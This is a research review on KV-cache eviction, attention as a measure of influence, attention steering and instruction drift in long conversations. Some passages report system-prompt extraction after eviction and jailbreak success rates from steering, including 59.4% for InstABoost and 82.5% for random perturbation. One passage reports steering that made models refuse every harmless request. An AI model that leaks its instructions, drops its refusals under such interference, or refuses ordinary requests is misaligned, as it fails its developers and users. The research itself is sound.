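Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, tested the effect of eviction timing with four models and about 74,000 answers. When the eviction method could use the question, keeping 25% of a 16,000-token cache left accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 51.5% for the full cache, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and 81.5%, compared with 82.0%, on a test of finding the right passage. When eviction came before the question, the models failed on 40% to 58% of the questions they had answered correctly with the full cache.

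They also simulated an assistant that had to remember thirty facts from a thirty-turn conversation. When the assistant kept only the highest-scoring 10% of its cache, it answered 9% of the questions about those facts. When it kept 30%, it answered at most 19%. In one conversation where it kept 15%, it invented an office wifi password with 97.7% confidence.

Xie and Alanwar prove that when a method chooses which tokens to evict by a deterministic rule that ignores their value vectors, no one can tell from what is left in the cache how much damage the eviction did. They shuffled the evicted tokens' value vectors in six different ways, and the error in the attention output ranged from 0.014 to 0.898 even though the remaining cache was identical each time. If a method instead evicts tokens at random with known probabilities, the remaining tokens are enough to estimate the error.

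This problem is harder for system prompts because developers write them before any user has asked anything. A rule about refunds may receive little attention in a hundred conversations but determine the right answer in the next one.

A small share of the tokens can be enough for a single request when the cache is chosen with hindsight. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *RAVEL-KV*, ran Mistral-7B on 1,331 requests, using the full cache and 20 combinations of eviction method and cache size. For each request, they picked the smallest cache whose answer scored no more than 0.10 below the full-cache answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, these caches kept 6% of the tokens, close to the popular figure of five per cent. But choosing them required the scores of all 20 attempts, some of which may have succeeded by luck, and no single combination worked for every request.

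### What eviction does to instructions

If 95% of a system prompt were unused, a model should still obey it after most of the prompt's tokens are removed. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. It used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as which language to answer in.

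Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. With StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, Llama 3 almost always followed instructions about language after light eviction, but its adherence fell quickly as the cache shrank further. Prompts with several instructions also began to fail earlier than prompts with one.

The team then built system prompts from a defense, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a directive, which was an ordinary IFEval instruction. They gave the model either a request that the directive applied to or a request to repeat its instructions. When the defense came first, the models generally followed the directive well even after heavy eviction, but as eviction increased they soon began to reveal it when asked. Leakage fell again at the highest levels of eviction because too little of the text was left to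 repeat. When the directive came first, the models quickly got worse at following it as eviction increased.

The share of each part that survived explains much of this. StreamingLLM favors the later instruction by design. SnapKV does so because the tokens it uses for scoring come from the end of the prompt, and H2O probably does so because tokens tend to attend to their neighbors. None of these reasons depends on how important an instruction is. TOVA, which keeps the tokens that the last token attends to most, tended to keep the defense in either order. Chen and colleagues speculate that its commanding wording helped. Nearly all of the defense was in capitals, but the experiment had no lowercase version to show whether that made a difference.

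Evicting equally from both parts isn't enough to prevent failures. K-Norm, which evicts the tokens with the longest key vectors, removed similar shares of both parts but still caused many failures because it kept the wrong tokens within each part.

Two changes helped. The first protected the defense's key words from eviction, including "DO NOT DISCLOSE" and the refusal the model was supposed to give. The second made each method keep the same share of both parts. Each change's score was the average of the gain in adherence and the fall in leakage, with 40% to 70% of the tokens evicted. On Llama 3, equal shares improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 and SnapKV by 0.05. The gain for H2O was less than 0.01, too small to distinguish from no effect.

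These failures suggest that a model with its full cache does use its instructions, even when their tokens receive little attention. The instructions worked while their tokens were in the cache and failed after eviction, even when the method had evicted those tokens because their attention scores were low.

### Eviction methods in 2026

Newer methods lose less, partly because they no longer rely on attention weights alone. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, estimate how much removing each token would change the model's next-token probabilities, and evict the tokens with the smallest effect. The table compares their method with SnapKV on Qwen3-8B, using LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, and RULER tests of 16,000 tokens.

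| Tokens evicted | LongBench, SnapKV | LongBench, Hwang and colleagues | RULER, SnapKV | RULER, Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 48.9 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| 10% | 47.5 | 48.2 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| 50% | 45.1 | 47.9 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| 75% | 40.7 | 47.4 | 54.9 | 68.8 |
| 90% | 32.2 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 56.7 |

With 75% of the tokens removed, the newer method keeps 97% of the LongBench score. With 90% removed, still less than the 95% implied by the popular figure of 5%, it keeps 85% of the LongBench score and 71% of the RULER score.

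Some current methods choose which tokens to keep without seeing the question. These matter most for system prompts, because a provider can then reuse one compressed cache across many conversations, as *EchoPress* (2026) explains. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) first uses a quick estimate to find informative tokens, then has the model process those tokens again to decide which to keep. With only 2% of the cache, it beat the next best method by more than 40 points on RULER with Qwen3-8B, so the runner-up scored below 60 out of 100.

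Average scores can hide serious failures. In Rehman and Shafique's tests, SnapKV with a 256-token cache averaged 0.463, compared with 0.512 for the full cache, but 16% of requests lost more than 0.10. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) reports a more extreme case. After SnapKV evicted 10% of the tokens, its score on one retrieval task fell from 100 to 5.8, while four other methods still scored 100. SnapKV's average over all 13 tasks fell only from 86 to 74.

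Long reasoning is difficult too, because a model may need an early step again much later. *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested compression methods on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with a cache of 2,048 tokens, about 6% of the length of the longest solutions. Accuracy was 40.8% with the full cache, 20.0% with SnapKV, and 32.9% with TriAttention, the team's own method. With 3,072 tokens, TriAttention matched the full cache.

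Mao and colleagues give two reasons why many methods that work in the laboratory are hard to use in products. First, production systems calculate attention with FlashAttention, which is fast partly because it never stores the full set of weights. H2O has to add up those weights, so using it means giving up that speed. Second, these systems divide memory into blocks of about 16 tokens and can free a block only when it is empty. Evicting 14,400 of 16,000 tokens can therefore free almost no memory, because the other 1,600 may be scattered over about 1,000 blocks. TriAttention avoids both problems by scoring tokens without attention weights and moving the remaining tokens together.

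Researchers still test eviction almost entirely on accuracy, according to *AnchorKV* (2026), and rarely check whether a model continues to refuse harmful requests.

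## Whether attention weight measures influence

Deleting tokens from the cache shows what a model loses without them, but the popular advice assumes that a small attention weight means a small effect. Researchers debated that assumption in 2019 without fully settling it.

### The 2019 dispute

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most were BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions and keep a running state at each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of those states, and the model used that average to make its prediction.

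If attention weights explain the predictions, removing a high-weight word should change the prediction more than removing a low-weight one. The correlation between a word's weight and the effect of removing it was only about 0.3 for movie reviews and 0.14 or less for posts about hockey and baseball, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

Moving attention weight to other words often left the prediction unchanged, which shouldn't happen if weight measures influence. In one negative review, the weight was concentrated on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found that concentrating it on "was" could give the same prediction. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. The clearest exception came from hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where a few words give away the diagnosis and taking weight off them did change the prediction.

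Jain and Wallace suspected that the running states were responsible, since the state at "was" can already contain information about "waste". Their results fit this explanation, because in a simpler model without running states, attention weights agreed much better with how sensitive the output was to small changes in each word, another measure of importance (0.65 for movie reviews, against 0.37 for the BiLSTM).

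*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the weak correlations but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the model that normally computes attention weights. A typical movie review has 179 words and the model only has to produce one number, so some other weighting is likely to give the same number.

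They also checked whether the models needed attention. With equal weight on every word, the F1 score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Shuffling the weights on the news articles therefore proves very little.

For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while using different weights. This worked fairly well, although the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the alternative ones, so the original weights had evidently picked out informative words. The alternative weights did about as well as the originals on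 one of the four datasets and much worse on the other three.

Both arguments are partly right. A word's attention weight poorly predicts how removing the word changes the output, and very different weights can produce the same output, but trained weights are not arbitrary. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar position in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by altering the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They found that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) adds that weights track importance only when the model's prediction depends on attention.

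The models in this dispute predate current language models and had one attention layer, where a transformer has dozens, so the correlations don't carry over. The reason for caution probably still applies, because a transformer mixes information between tokens in every layer.

### Weight times value

An attention weight is also only half of what determines a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output as a sum over tokens:

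output = sum of (weight of token i × transformed value vector of token i)

The head's output matrix converts each token's value vector into a transformed value vector, the form the layer adds to the current token's vector. Kobayashi and colleagues measure a token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its transformed value vector.

In an example with invented numbers, a sink token has an attention weight of 0.5 and a value vector of size 0.05, so it contributes 0.025 to the output. An instruction token has a weight of 0.02 and a value vector of size 2, so it contributes 0.04. The sink receives 25 times as much attention, but the instruction token contributes more.

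Something like this happens in BERT, an older Google model that reads a whole text at once. Kobayashi and colleagues ran it on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The markers that separate paragraphs received very large weights but contributed little, because their value vectors were smallest where their weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Ordinary words showed almost no such relation. BERT also gave frequent words smaller value vectors, but not smaller weights. If current models do the same, some of the heavy hitters that H2O keeps may contribute less than one would expect from their attention totals.

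The team then tested the measure against human judgment. They trained a model to translate German into English and used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with weight times value.

Value sizes matter in newer models too. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that they vary by nearly two orders of magnitude, so two tokens with the same attention weight can contribute very different amounts. Some eviction methods, including one that *DepthKV* (2026) uses, now rank tokens by attention multiplied by value size. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) explains that sinks get low scores under this approach because their value vectors are tiny, but models still fail without them, so the method has to protect the first few tokens with a separate rule.

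Two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, so the size of a contribution doesn't fully measure its influence. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accounts for direction by calculating how much each token's contribution raises the score of a particular next word. This is closer to measuring influence, but it covers only each token's direct contribution.

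### Routes through other tokens

Information about an instruction can also travel indirectly. If a system prompt includes "Answer in French", the tokens of the user's question can pick up that information in an early layer and pass it on to the last token before the answer in a later one.

The indirect route could carry more weight than the direct one. Suppose the last token gives 0.5% of its attention weight to the instruction and 40% to the question's tokens combined, and each of those tokens gave the instruction 10% in an earlier layer. The indirect route then carries 40% × 10% = 4%, eight times the direct share, even with only one intermediate step. Someone who measured attention only from the last token would miss it.

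Attention measured at that point can also fail to separate success from failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to use the word, "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention whether or not the model obeyed. The forbidden word inside the instruction received 1.2% when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed. These are averages over heads, so they could hide a few heads whose attention did differ between the two outcomes.

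### Three rules for shifting attention

All of this evidence comes from observing attention or from models unlike today's. A more direct test is to increase the attention a language model gives an instruction and see whether the model follows it better. Three methods do this without retraining the model.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind H2O, introduced PASTA in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the instruction by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

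*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) describes SpotLight, a method that applies to every attention head but acts only when the instruction's share of attention is below a target, usually 10%. It multiplies the instruction's weights by the target divided by the current share, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1, which always leaves the instruction's share slightly below the target.

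*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes InstABoost, a method that adds the same constant to the instruction's attention scores in every head. This is equivalent to multiplying the instruction's attention weights by a fixed number and then rescaling all the weights. The team tuned that number between 1 and 20.

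The table applies each rule to three imaginary heads.

| Instruction's share before | PASTA | SpotLight, target 10% | InstABoost, multiplier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 67.1% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 20% (no change) | 55.6% |

If a head already attends to the instruction, PASTA shifts nearly all of its attention there, while SpotLight leaves it unchanged. If a head gives the instruction almost no attention, SpotLight forces that attention up, while InstABoost leaves it close to zero.

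### What happened to adherence

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on two very old models, LLaMA-7B and GPT-J. They steered each attention head separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, then kept the heads that helped on all four. In LLaMA-7B, this left 25 to 86 of about 1,000 heads.

When the instruction asked for an answer in JSON, a structured data format, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 60.0% of the time without PASTA and 96.6% with it. GPT-J's rate rose from 28.8% to 91.5%. When the instruction was to replace "she" and "he" with "they", LLaMA-7B's score rose from 71.8% to 96.4% and GPT-J's from 39.9% to 93.0%.

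But the team had used examples of these same tasks to choose the heads. When they chose heads using only the other tasks, GPT-J produced valid JSON 46.7% of the time. Rewording the instruction without steering gave 63.3%. Steering attention was therefore one way to fix the problem, but not obviously the best one for GPT-J.

Venkateswaran and Contractor used seven newer models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, SpotLight raised the perfect-response rate, the share of outputs that obey every instruction in the prompt, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 42% to 51% and Qwen2.5 72B from 49% to 55%. PASTA's gains were smaller, and it made one model worse.

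SpotLight also helped when it highlighted facts instead of an instruction. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer 59% of the time with the relevant facts highlighted, compared with 54% without highlighting. SpotLight didn't help with instructions to be helpful or supportive. Following those instructions may depend more on the model's abilities than on what it attends to.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B, using 15 tasks. The table gives the average success rate in percent for each type of task. In "persona" tasks, the model is told to adopt a character, and in "emotion" tasks, it is told to express a feeling such as sadness. In the jailbreaking tasks, success means the model complies with a request it would normally refuse.

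| Task type | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 16.0 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 4.3 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Question answering | 59.0 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Toxicity | 5.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

The emotion results are good evidence that attention matters, since all three methods improved on the plain instruction by at least 13 points. The jailbreaking result is much harder to interpret. Pushing the model's internal vectors in a random direction succeeded 82.5% of the time. If random interference can stop the model from refusing, InstABoost's 59.4% may partly reflect the same disruption rather than closer attention to the instruction. On question answering and toxicity, none of the methods beat the instruction alone.

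### The cost of too much attention

Giving more attention to an instruction leaves less for the rest of the prompt, often including the task. With GPT-J, PASTA raised the rate of valid JSON to 91.5%, but the share of answers that were both valid JSON and correct fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. LLaMA-7B improved on both measures. When Zhang and colleagues steered every head in LLaMA-7B, however, it did worse on the JSON task than with no steering. Steering more heads made the model follow instructions more closely up to a point, after which correctness and fluency declined.

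SpotLight and InstABoost steer every head and usually avoid this, probably because they shift attention less drastically, though SpotLight made a model's text incoherent when given an extreme target. Raising the target also made models refuse harmful requests more often, as instructed, but they refused harmless ones more often too. In the same tests, PASTA made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request.

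In an example from Guardieiro and colleagues' sadness task, the model was asked "How do you define art?" It gave a sad answer about art with SpotLight's target at 20%, but at 40% it described its deep sadness and never discussed art. With InstABoost, the answer was still about art at a multiplier of 19, though a little less fluent than at 3.

Kang and Kim (2026) found more damage in an outside comparison, reported in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. They gave a model mathematics problems along with a rule about the format of the answer.

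| Method | Followed the format | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Plain prompt with solved examples | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| SpotLight | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| Kang and Kim's method | 99.1% | 86.9% |

With both older methods, the model followed the format almost perfectly but did far worse at the mathematics, which Kang and Kim call oversteering. A variant of each method did less harm, and the better SpotLight variant still solved 78.7% of the problems. Kang and Kim's own method also strengthens the instruction's keys, but at each step it accepts the steered model's token only if the unsteered model also gave that token a high enough probability. Otherwise, it steers fewer layers and tries again. However, lengthening the prompt with solved examples worked just as well.

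Steering is also slow because, like H2O, it can't use FlashAttention. Zeng and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 2.4 times.

### From a low weight to no effect

When researchers raise the attention an instruction receives and change nothing else, adherence often rises. Attention weight is therefore a cause of adherence, at least for some instructions in some models. This supports part of the popular advice, since dilution lowers the same quantity that these experiments raise. But the experiments don't measure how much adherence a model loses when a longer prompt lowers a weight from, say, 2% to 1%. PASTA, by contrast, can multiply an instruction's share of attention by more than thirty in a single step.

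A low attention weight doesn't show that the model ignored an instruction. In the tests on Llama 3 8B, adding an instruction raised success on the emotion tasks from 4.3% to 69.3% without steering, and SpotLight raised it further to 92.7%. SpotLight acts only in heads where the instruction's share of attention is below a target, so some heads must have been below that target before steering. The instruction therefore had most of its effect while its weight in those heads was below the target.

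Influence can also change greatly without anyone editing the attention weights. Zeng and colleagues tested prompts in which the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system prompt in only 6.8% of cases. In the heads where the user's instruction was contributing more, the team then enlarged the value vectors of the system prompt's instruction and shrank those of the user's. The model then obeyed the system prompt in 83.5% of cases. Some of that gain came from weakening the user's instruction, so the result doesn't show how much strengthening the system prompt would help on its own. But a developer who looked only at the attention weights on the stored prompt could not have seen what the team had changed.

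## How a system prompt's influence changes as a conversation grows

Even a one-sentence system prompt can be diluted, because every message after it adds tokens to the context. If dilution weakens instructions, a model should follow its system prompt less often late in a conversation than at the start. Researchers call this decline instruction drift.

### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind SnapKV, were the first to measure drift, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of the same chatbot each its own system prompt, such as one to reply in French and one to sound joyful, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test the copy playing the assistant at a given round, they replaced the other copy's latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London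 as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's estimate of the probability that the answer was in French.

The team wrote 100 system prompts and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between random pairs. Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less over the eight rounds, and gradually adopted the other copy's instruction. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. The adopted instruction suggests that dilution doesn't fully explain the decline. The other copy's system prompt was never in the assistant's context, so the instruction could only have come from the messages that the other copy wrote.

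Li and colleagues then examined attention in the smaller Llama 2 7B. In one head of layer 24, they summed the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens. The total stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next reply. If attention were uniform, the total would decline smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. Their explanation is that the model's own tokens have vectors similar to those of the prompt, while the user's tokens have vectors that point in new directions. They proved a version of this for a simplified transformer.

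The evidence that falling attention caused the drift was weak. It came from 12 conversations and one attention head, in a smaller model than the one that drifted. By the paper's own account, it shows only that the two declines occur together.

The proposed remedy, split-softmax, is another form of attention steering. If the system prompt receives a share π of a head's attention, the method raises that share to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and a share of 64% becomes 80%. The team compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before user messages, and with running the model both with and without the prompt and amplifying the difference between the outputs. All three methods improved adherence but lowered MMLU scores. For a similar drop in MMLU, split-softmax did better in early rounds and repetition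 did better in later ones. Amplifying the difference worked very well in the first round but not in long conversations.

### The share of a prompt and the share of a rule

Li and colleagues measured the attention on the whole system prompt, which can change very differently from the attention on one rule within it. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t others receives P/(P + t) of the attention. The table compares a 500-token prompt with a 5,000-token one, each containing a 50-token rule.

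| Tokens after the prompt | 500-token prompt | Rule in the 500-token prompt | 5,000-token prompt | Rule in the 5,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| 4,500 | 10% | 1% | 53% | 0.5% |
| 45,000 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 10% | 0.10% |

After 4,500 tokens of conversation, the longer prompt has five times the weight of the shorter one, but the rule inside it has only about half the weight it has in the shorter prompt. Lengthening a prompt can therefore increase its total weight while reducing the weight of each rule.

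Whether the whole prompt's share of attention matters, or only the share that goes to a single rule, depends on whether the rest of the prompt supports that rule. Ten paragraphs that describe the same persona can reinforce one another, but a paragraph about formatting doesn't reinforce a refund policy.

The disadvantage of a long prompt also shrinks as the conversation grows. At the start, the rule in the 5,000-token prompt has a tenth of the weight it would have in the shorter prompt. After 45,000 tokens of conversation, it has about nine tenths.

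### How quickly influence fades

That arithmetic covers only attention weights. To measure a prompt's influence, Xiang put two different prompts before the same human-written text. The models had 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, most prompts were under 35 tokens, and the text ran to about 2,000 tokens.

The difference between the two sets of internal vectors shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. An α of 1 would mean that the difference halves each time t doubles, as a fixed prompt's share eventually does under uniform attention. In trained models, beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7, so each doubling of t left 62% to 68% of the difference, and a tenfold increase left 20% to 28%.

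A bigger change in the prompt made the initial difference larger but barely affected how fast it faded. In the last layer measured in the smallest model, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word.

Forgetting was slower in untrained models, with an α of about 0.2 to 0.5. Most of the lasting influence in these models passed indirectly through later tokens, a route Xiang calls relay. Training weakened relay early on, before attention sinks appeared, so sinks can't have started the forgetting in the model Xiang followed through training.

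Xiang also proves an upper limit on the difference. For a model with L layers, it is at most

constant × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The proof assumes that attention scores stay within fixed bounds and that the vectors entering each layer's normalization step don't shrink towards zero. If the text after the prompt is held fixed, the prompt's influence must approach zero as t increases, because t grows faster than any power of its logarithm.

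The limit is of little use for conversations of ordinary length, however. The constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The limit is also informative only when t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. In the early layers of a small trained model, the median gap was 17 to 18, which makes e^Δ more than ten million. For a 500-token prompt, the conversation would have to be billions of tokens long. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the measured values of α, as the paper makes clear.

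It also matters that the text is fixed, because a real model writes its own replies and the prompt affects them. Xiang let two small models write freely, then trained a classifier to tell from a few words of the output which of two prompts the model had received. The classifier eventually could not detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but after 512 tokens it could still identify the prompt's language with 81% to 84% accuracy. Once a reply has begun in French, every later word follows French text, and the prompt matters much less. A rule such as "never mention a competitor" leaves no comparable trace in replies where a competitor would not have come up anyway.

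### Why attention weights gave the wrong answer

Xiang tried to predict α from the attention that later tokens gave to the prompt. This worked only for a short period of training, around steps 512 to 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, attention to the prompt did not capture influence relayed through other tokens. Afterwards, attention sinks and punctuation inside the prompt dominated the attention weights but carried no information that distinguished one prompt from another.

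Xiang also adjusted each head separately to stop its attention to the prompt from falling with distance. In the fully trained model this only partly worked, and the typical head's attention still declined. But the prompt's influence grew with distance, which again shows that attention weights don't measure influence.

### Boosting the prompt

A simpler intervention raises the score of every prompt token by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the context length. At full strength, this would exactly cancel dilution in a head with uniform attention. It lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last layer measured in the smallest trained model, but raised perplexity by 16%. At half strength, it lowered α to 0.48 and raised perplexity by 2.6%.

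As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt. At full strength, this lowered α only to 0.53, so most of the effect came from attention to the prompt itself. Xiang concludes that forgetting requires dilution, but that may be too strong, since extra attention could offset a loss of influence from any cause.

The boost also improved adherence. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B, a chat model with half a billion parameters, to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Without the boost, 31% of its outputs were entirely in French, compared with 94% with the boost at half strength. A model three times the size improved from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

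But the boosted models also wrote about the instruction. In the larger model, the share of outputs that discussed it in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test probably exaggerates this problem, because it forced the models to keep writing after their stories had ended. A constant boost of the same average strength worked equally well in the larger model and made it discuss the instruction less. The benefit therefore came from giving the instruction more attention, not from increasing the boost as the context grew.

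In eight-turn conversations, where a user asked in English for one chapter after another, the gains were much smaller. The larger model stayed in French throughout 25 conversations (78%) without a boost, 29 (91%) with the stronger of two growing boosts and 28 (88%) with a constant one. Each condition had only 32 conversations, and Xiang describes the differences as trends.

### Drift in newer models

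Newer models still drift. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using constraints from real chats, such as a demand for snarky replies. When the user gave one constraint in the first message and never repeated it, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%.

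These constraints were in the user's messages, so the test may not reflect how well models follow a system prompt. When a conversation outgrew a model's context, the test dropped the oldest messages, which could include the constraint. But accuracy also fell by 27% in another version of the test, where every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns. Missing text therefore can't explain all of the decline, although this version sometimes had several constraints active at once.

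In a third version, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. If attention were uniform, a constraint introduced at turn 41 would get no more weight at that turn than an equally long one from turn 1. But accuracy on each new constraint returned to about the level of the first turn, then often fell faster than it had the first time. So context length alone doesn't determine adherence. Newer instructions have an advantage, perhaps because attention heads favor nearby tokens or because the conversation doesn't yet contain replies that break them.

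In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) continued each conversation until the model failed three turns in a row. OpenAI's GPT-5 lasted about 19 turns and followed every instruction in 14 of them, while Gemini 3 Pro lasted about 16 and followed every instruction in 11. The simulated users kept adding, changing and removing constraints, so these failures include trouble tracking those changes as well as drift.

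Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of a system prompt in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated how strongly each stretch of the conversation showed symptoms, from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28.

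Some of this fall could have a harmless cause, since a student who has already described a distracted morning may have less reason to show the same symptoms later. The main results average over the four models, so they don't show how much GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 drifted individually. Both are older than OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which none of these studies tested.

### Causes other than dilution

Models can drift from instructions that they can still repeat. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) asked seven models to keep improving a research proposal that had to meet fixed constraints. Their proposals stopped meeting the constraints, even though the models restated them almost perfectly when asked. This shows that the information was still available and that pressure to improve the proposal could outweigh it. It doesn't rule out dilution while the model is writing the proposal,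 because a question about the constraints might draw attention back to them.

Earlier replies in a conversation can also make a model more or less likely to follow its instructions. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, adherence to early instructions held steady or improved as conversations grew longer. The test supplied the assistant's earlier replies, which already followed the instructions, so the model had a growing number of good examples to imitate. In an ordinary conversation, one bad reply could make later replies less likely to follow the instructions.

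Training seems to matter as well. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards a requested concept at every token, so the steering doesn't get further away as the conversation grows. Its effect still weakened. Over turns 2 to 10, it scored 0.65 lower on a scale from 0 to 2 than when the model received the same requests separately, and by turn 10 its score was 0.75. A version trained on examples that included earlier conversation stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. Models trained mostly on short exchanges may therefore drift partly because their training included few long ones.

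An unclear system prompt can cause apparent drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested models as agents that managed a budget and held stocks. GPT-5 mini did not always pursue its assigned goal when the prompt left out that the budget included stocks it already held. With a slightly longer prompt that stated this requirement, it pursued the goal consistently. Most of the other models changed much less.

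### Whether reminders help

Reminders usually help, but their effect can wear off quickly. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns as the user's requests began to conflict with it. Restating the constraints on the fourth turn fixed the problem immediately. GPT-4.1 followed the constraints throughout without a reminder.

Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder across 1,200 conversations. The first was a two-sentence note telling the model to remember its persona, and the second repeated the whole persona. The third was a specific correction, written by a separate model that compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply. The first two kinds came either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far from its starting point,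 while the corrections came only when the score had moved too far.

| Reminder | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | none |
| Short note, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short note, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
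| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% figure overstates how well the corrections worked because it covers only the period after turn 8, when reminders could begin to work, and scores had already fallen considerably by then. The model that wrote the corrections was also given ratings on the same symptom scale that the judges used, so it could target what they would measure. Correcting only after signs of drift had no clear advantage over correcting on a fixed schedule.

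The scores also show that a reminder's effect can be brief. With the fixed schedule, the average score changed by less than one point in stretches that included a reminder. In stretches without one, it fell by about five points, although these include the steep decline at the start.

*ContextEcho* (2026) found a similar loss in long coding sessions. Over the 100 messages after one restatement of the goal, the model's behavior moved back towards that of sessions without a restatement. Adding an example of the desired reply made the restatement's effect last much longer. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 5, repeating the initial instruction just before the test question restored the model's tone as well as the example did. The test doesn't show how long that effect would last, because the question came immediately after the repeated instruction.

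Developers already use reminders in products. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that receives short, relevant reminders during long sessions, such as one to run tests after editing code. The agent's developers found that the model complied noticeably more often when the reminders came as user messages rather than system messages. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5, quoted in Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models*, says that adherence to formatting instructions can decline in long conversations and recommends repeating the instructions every three to five user messages.

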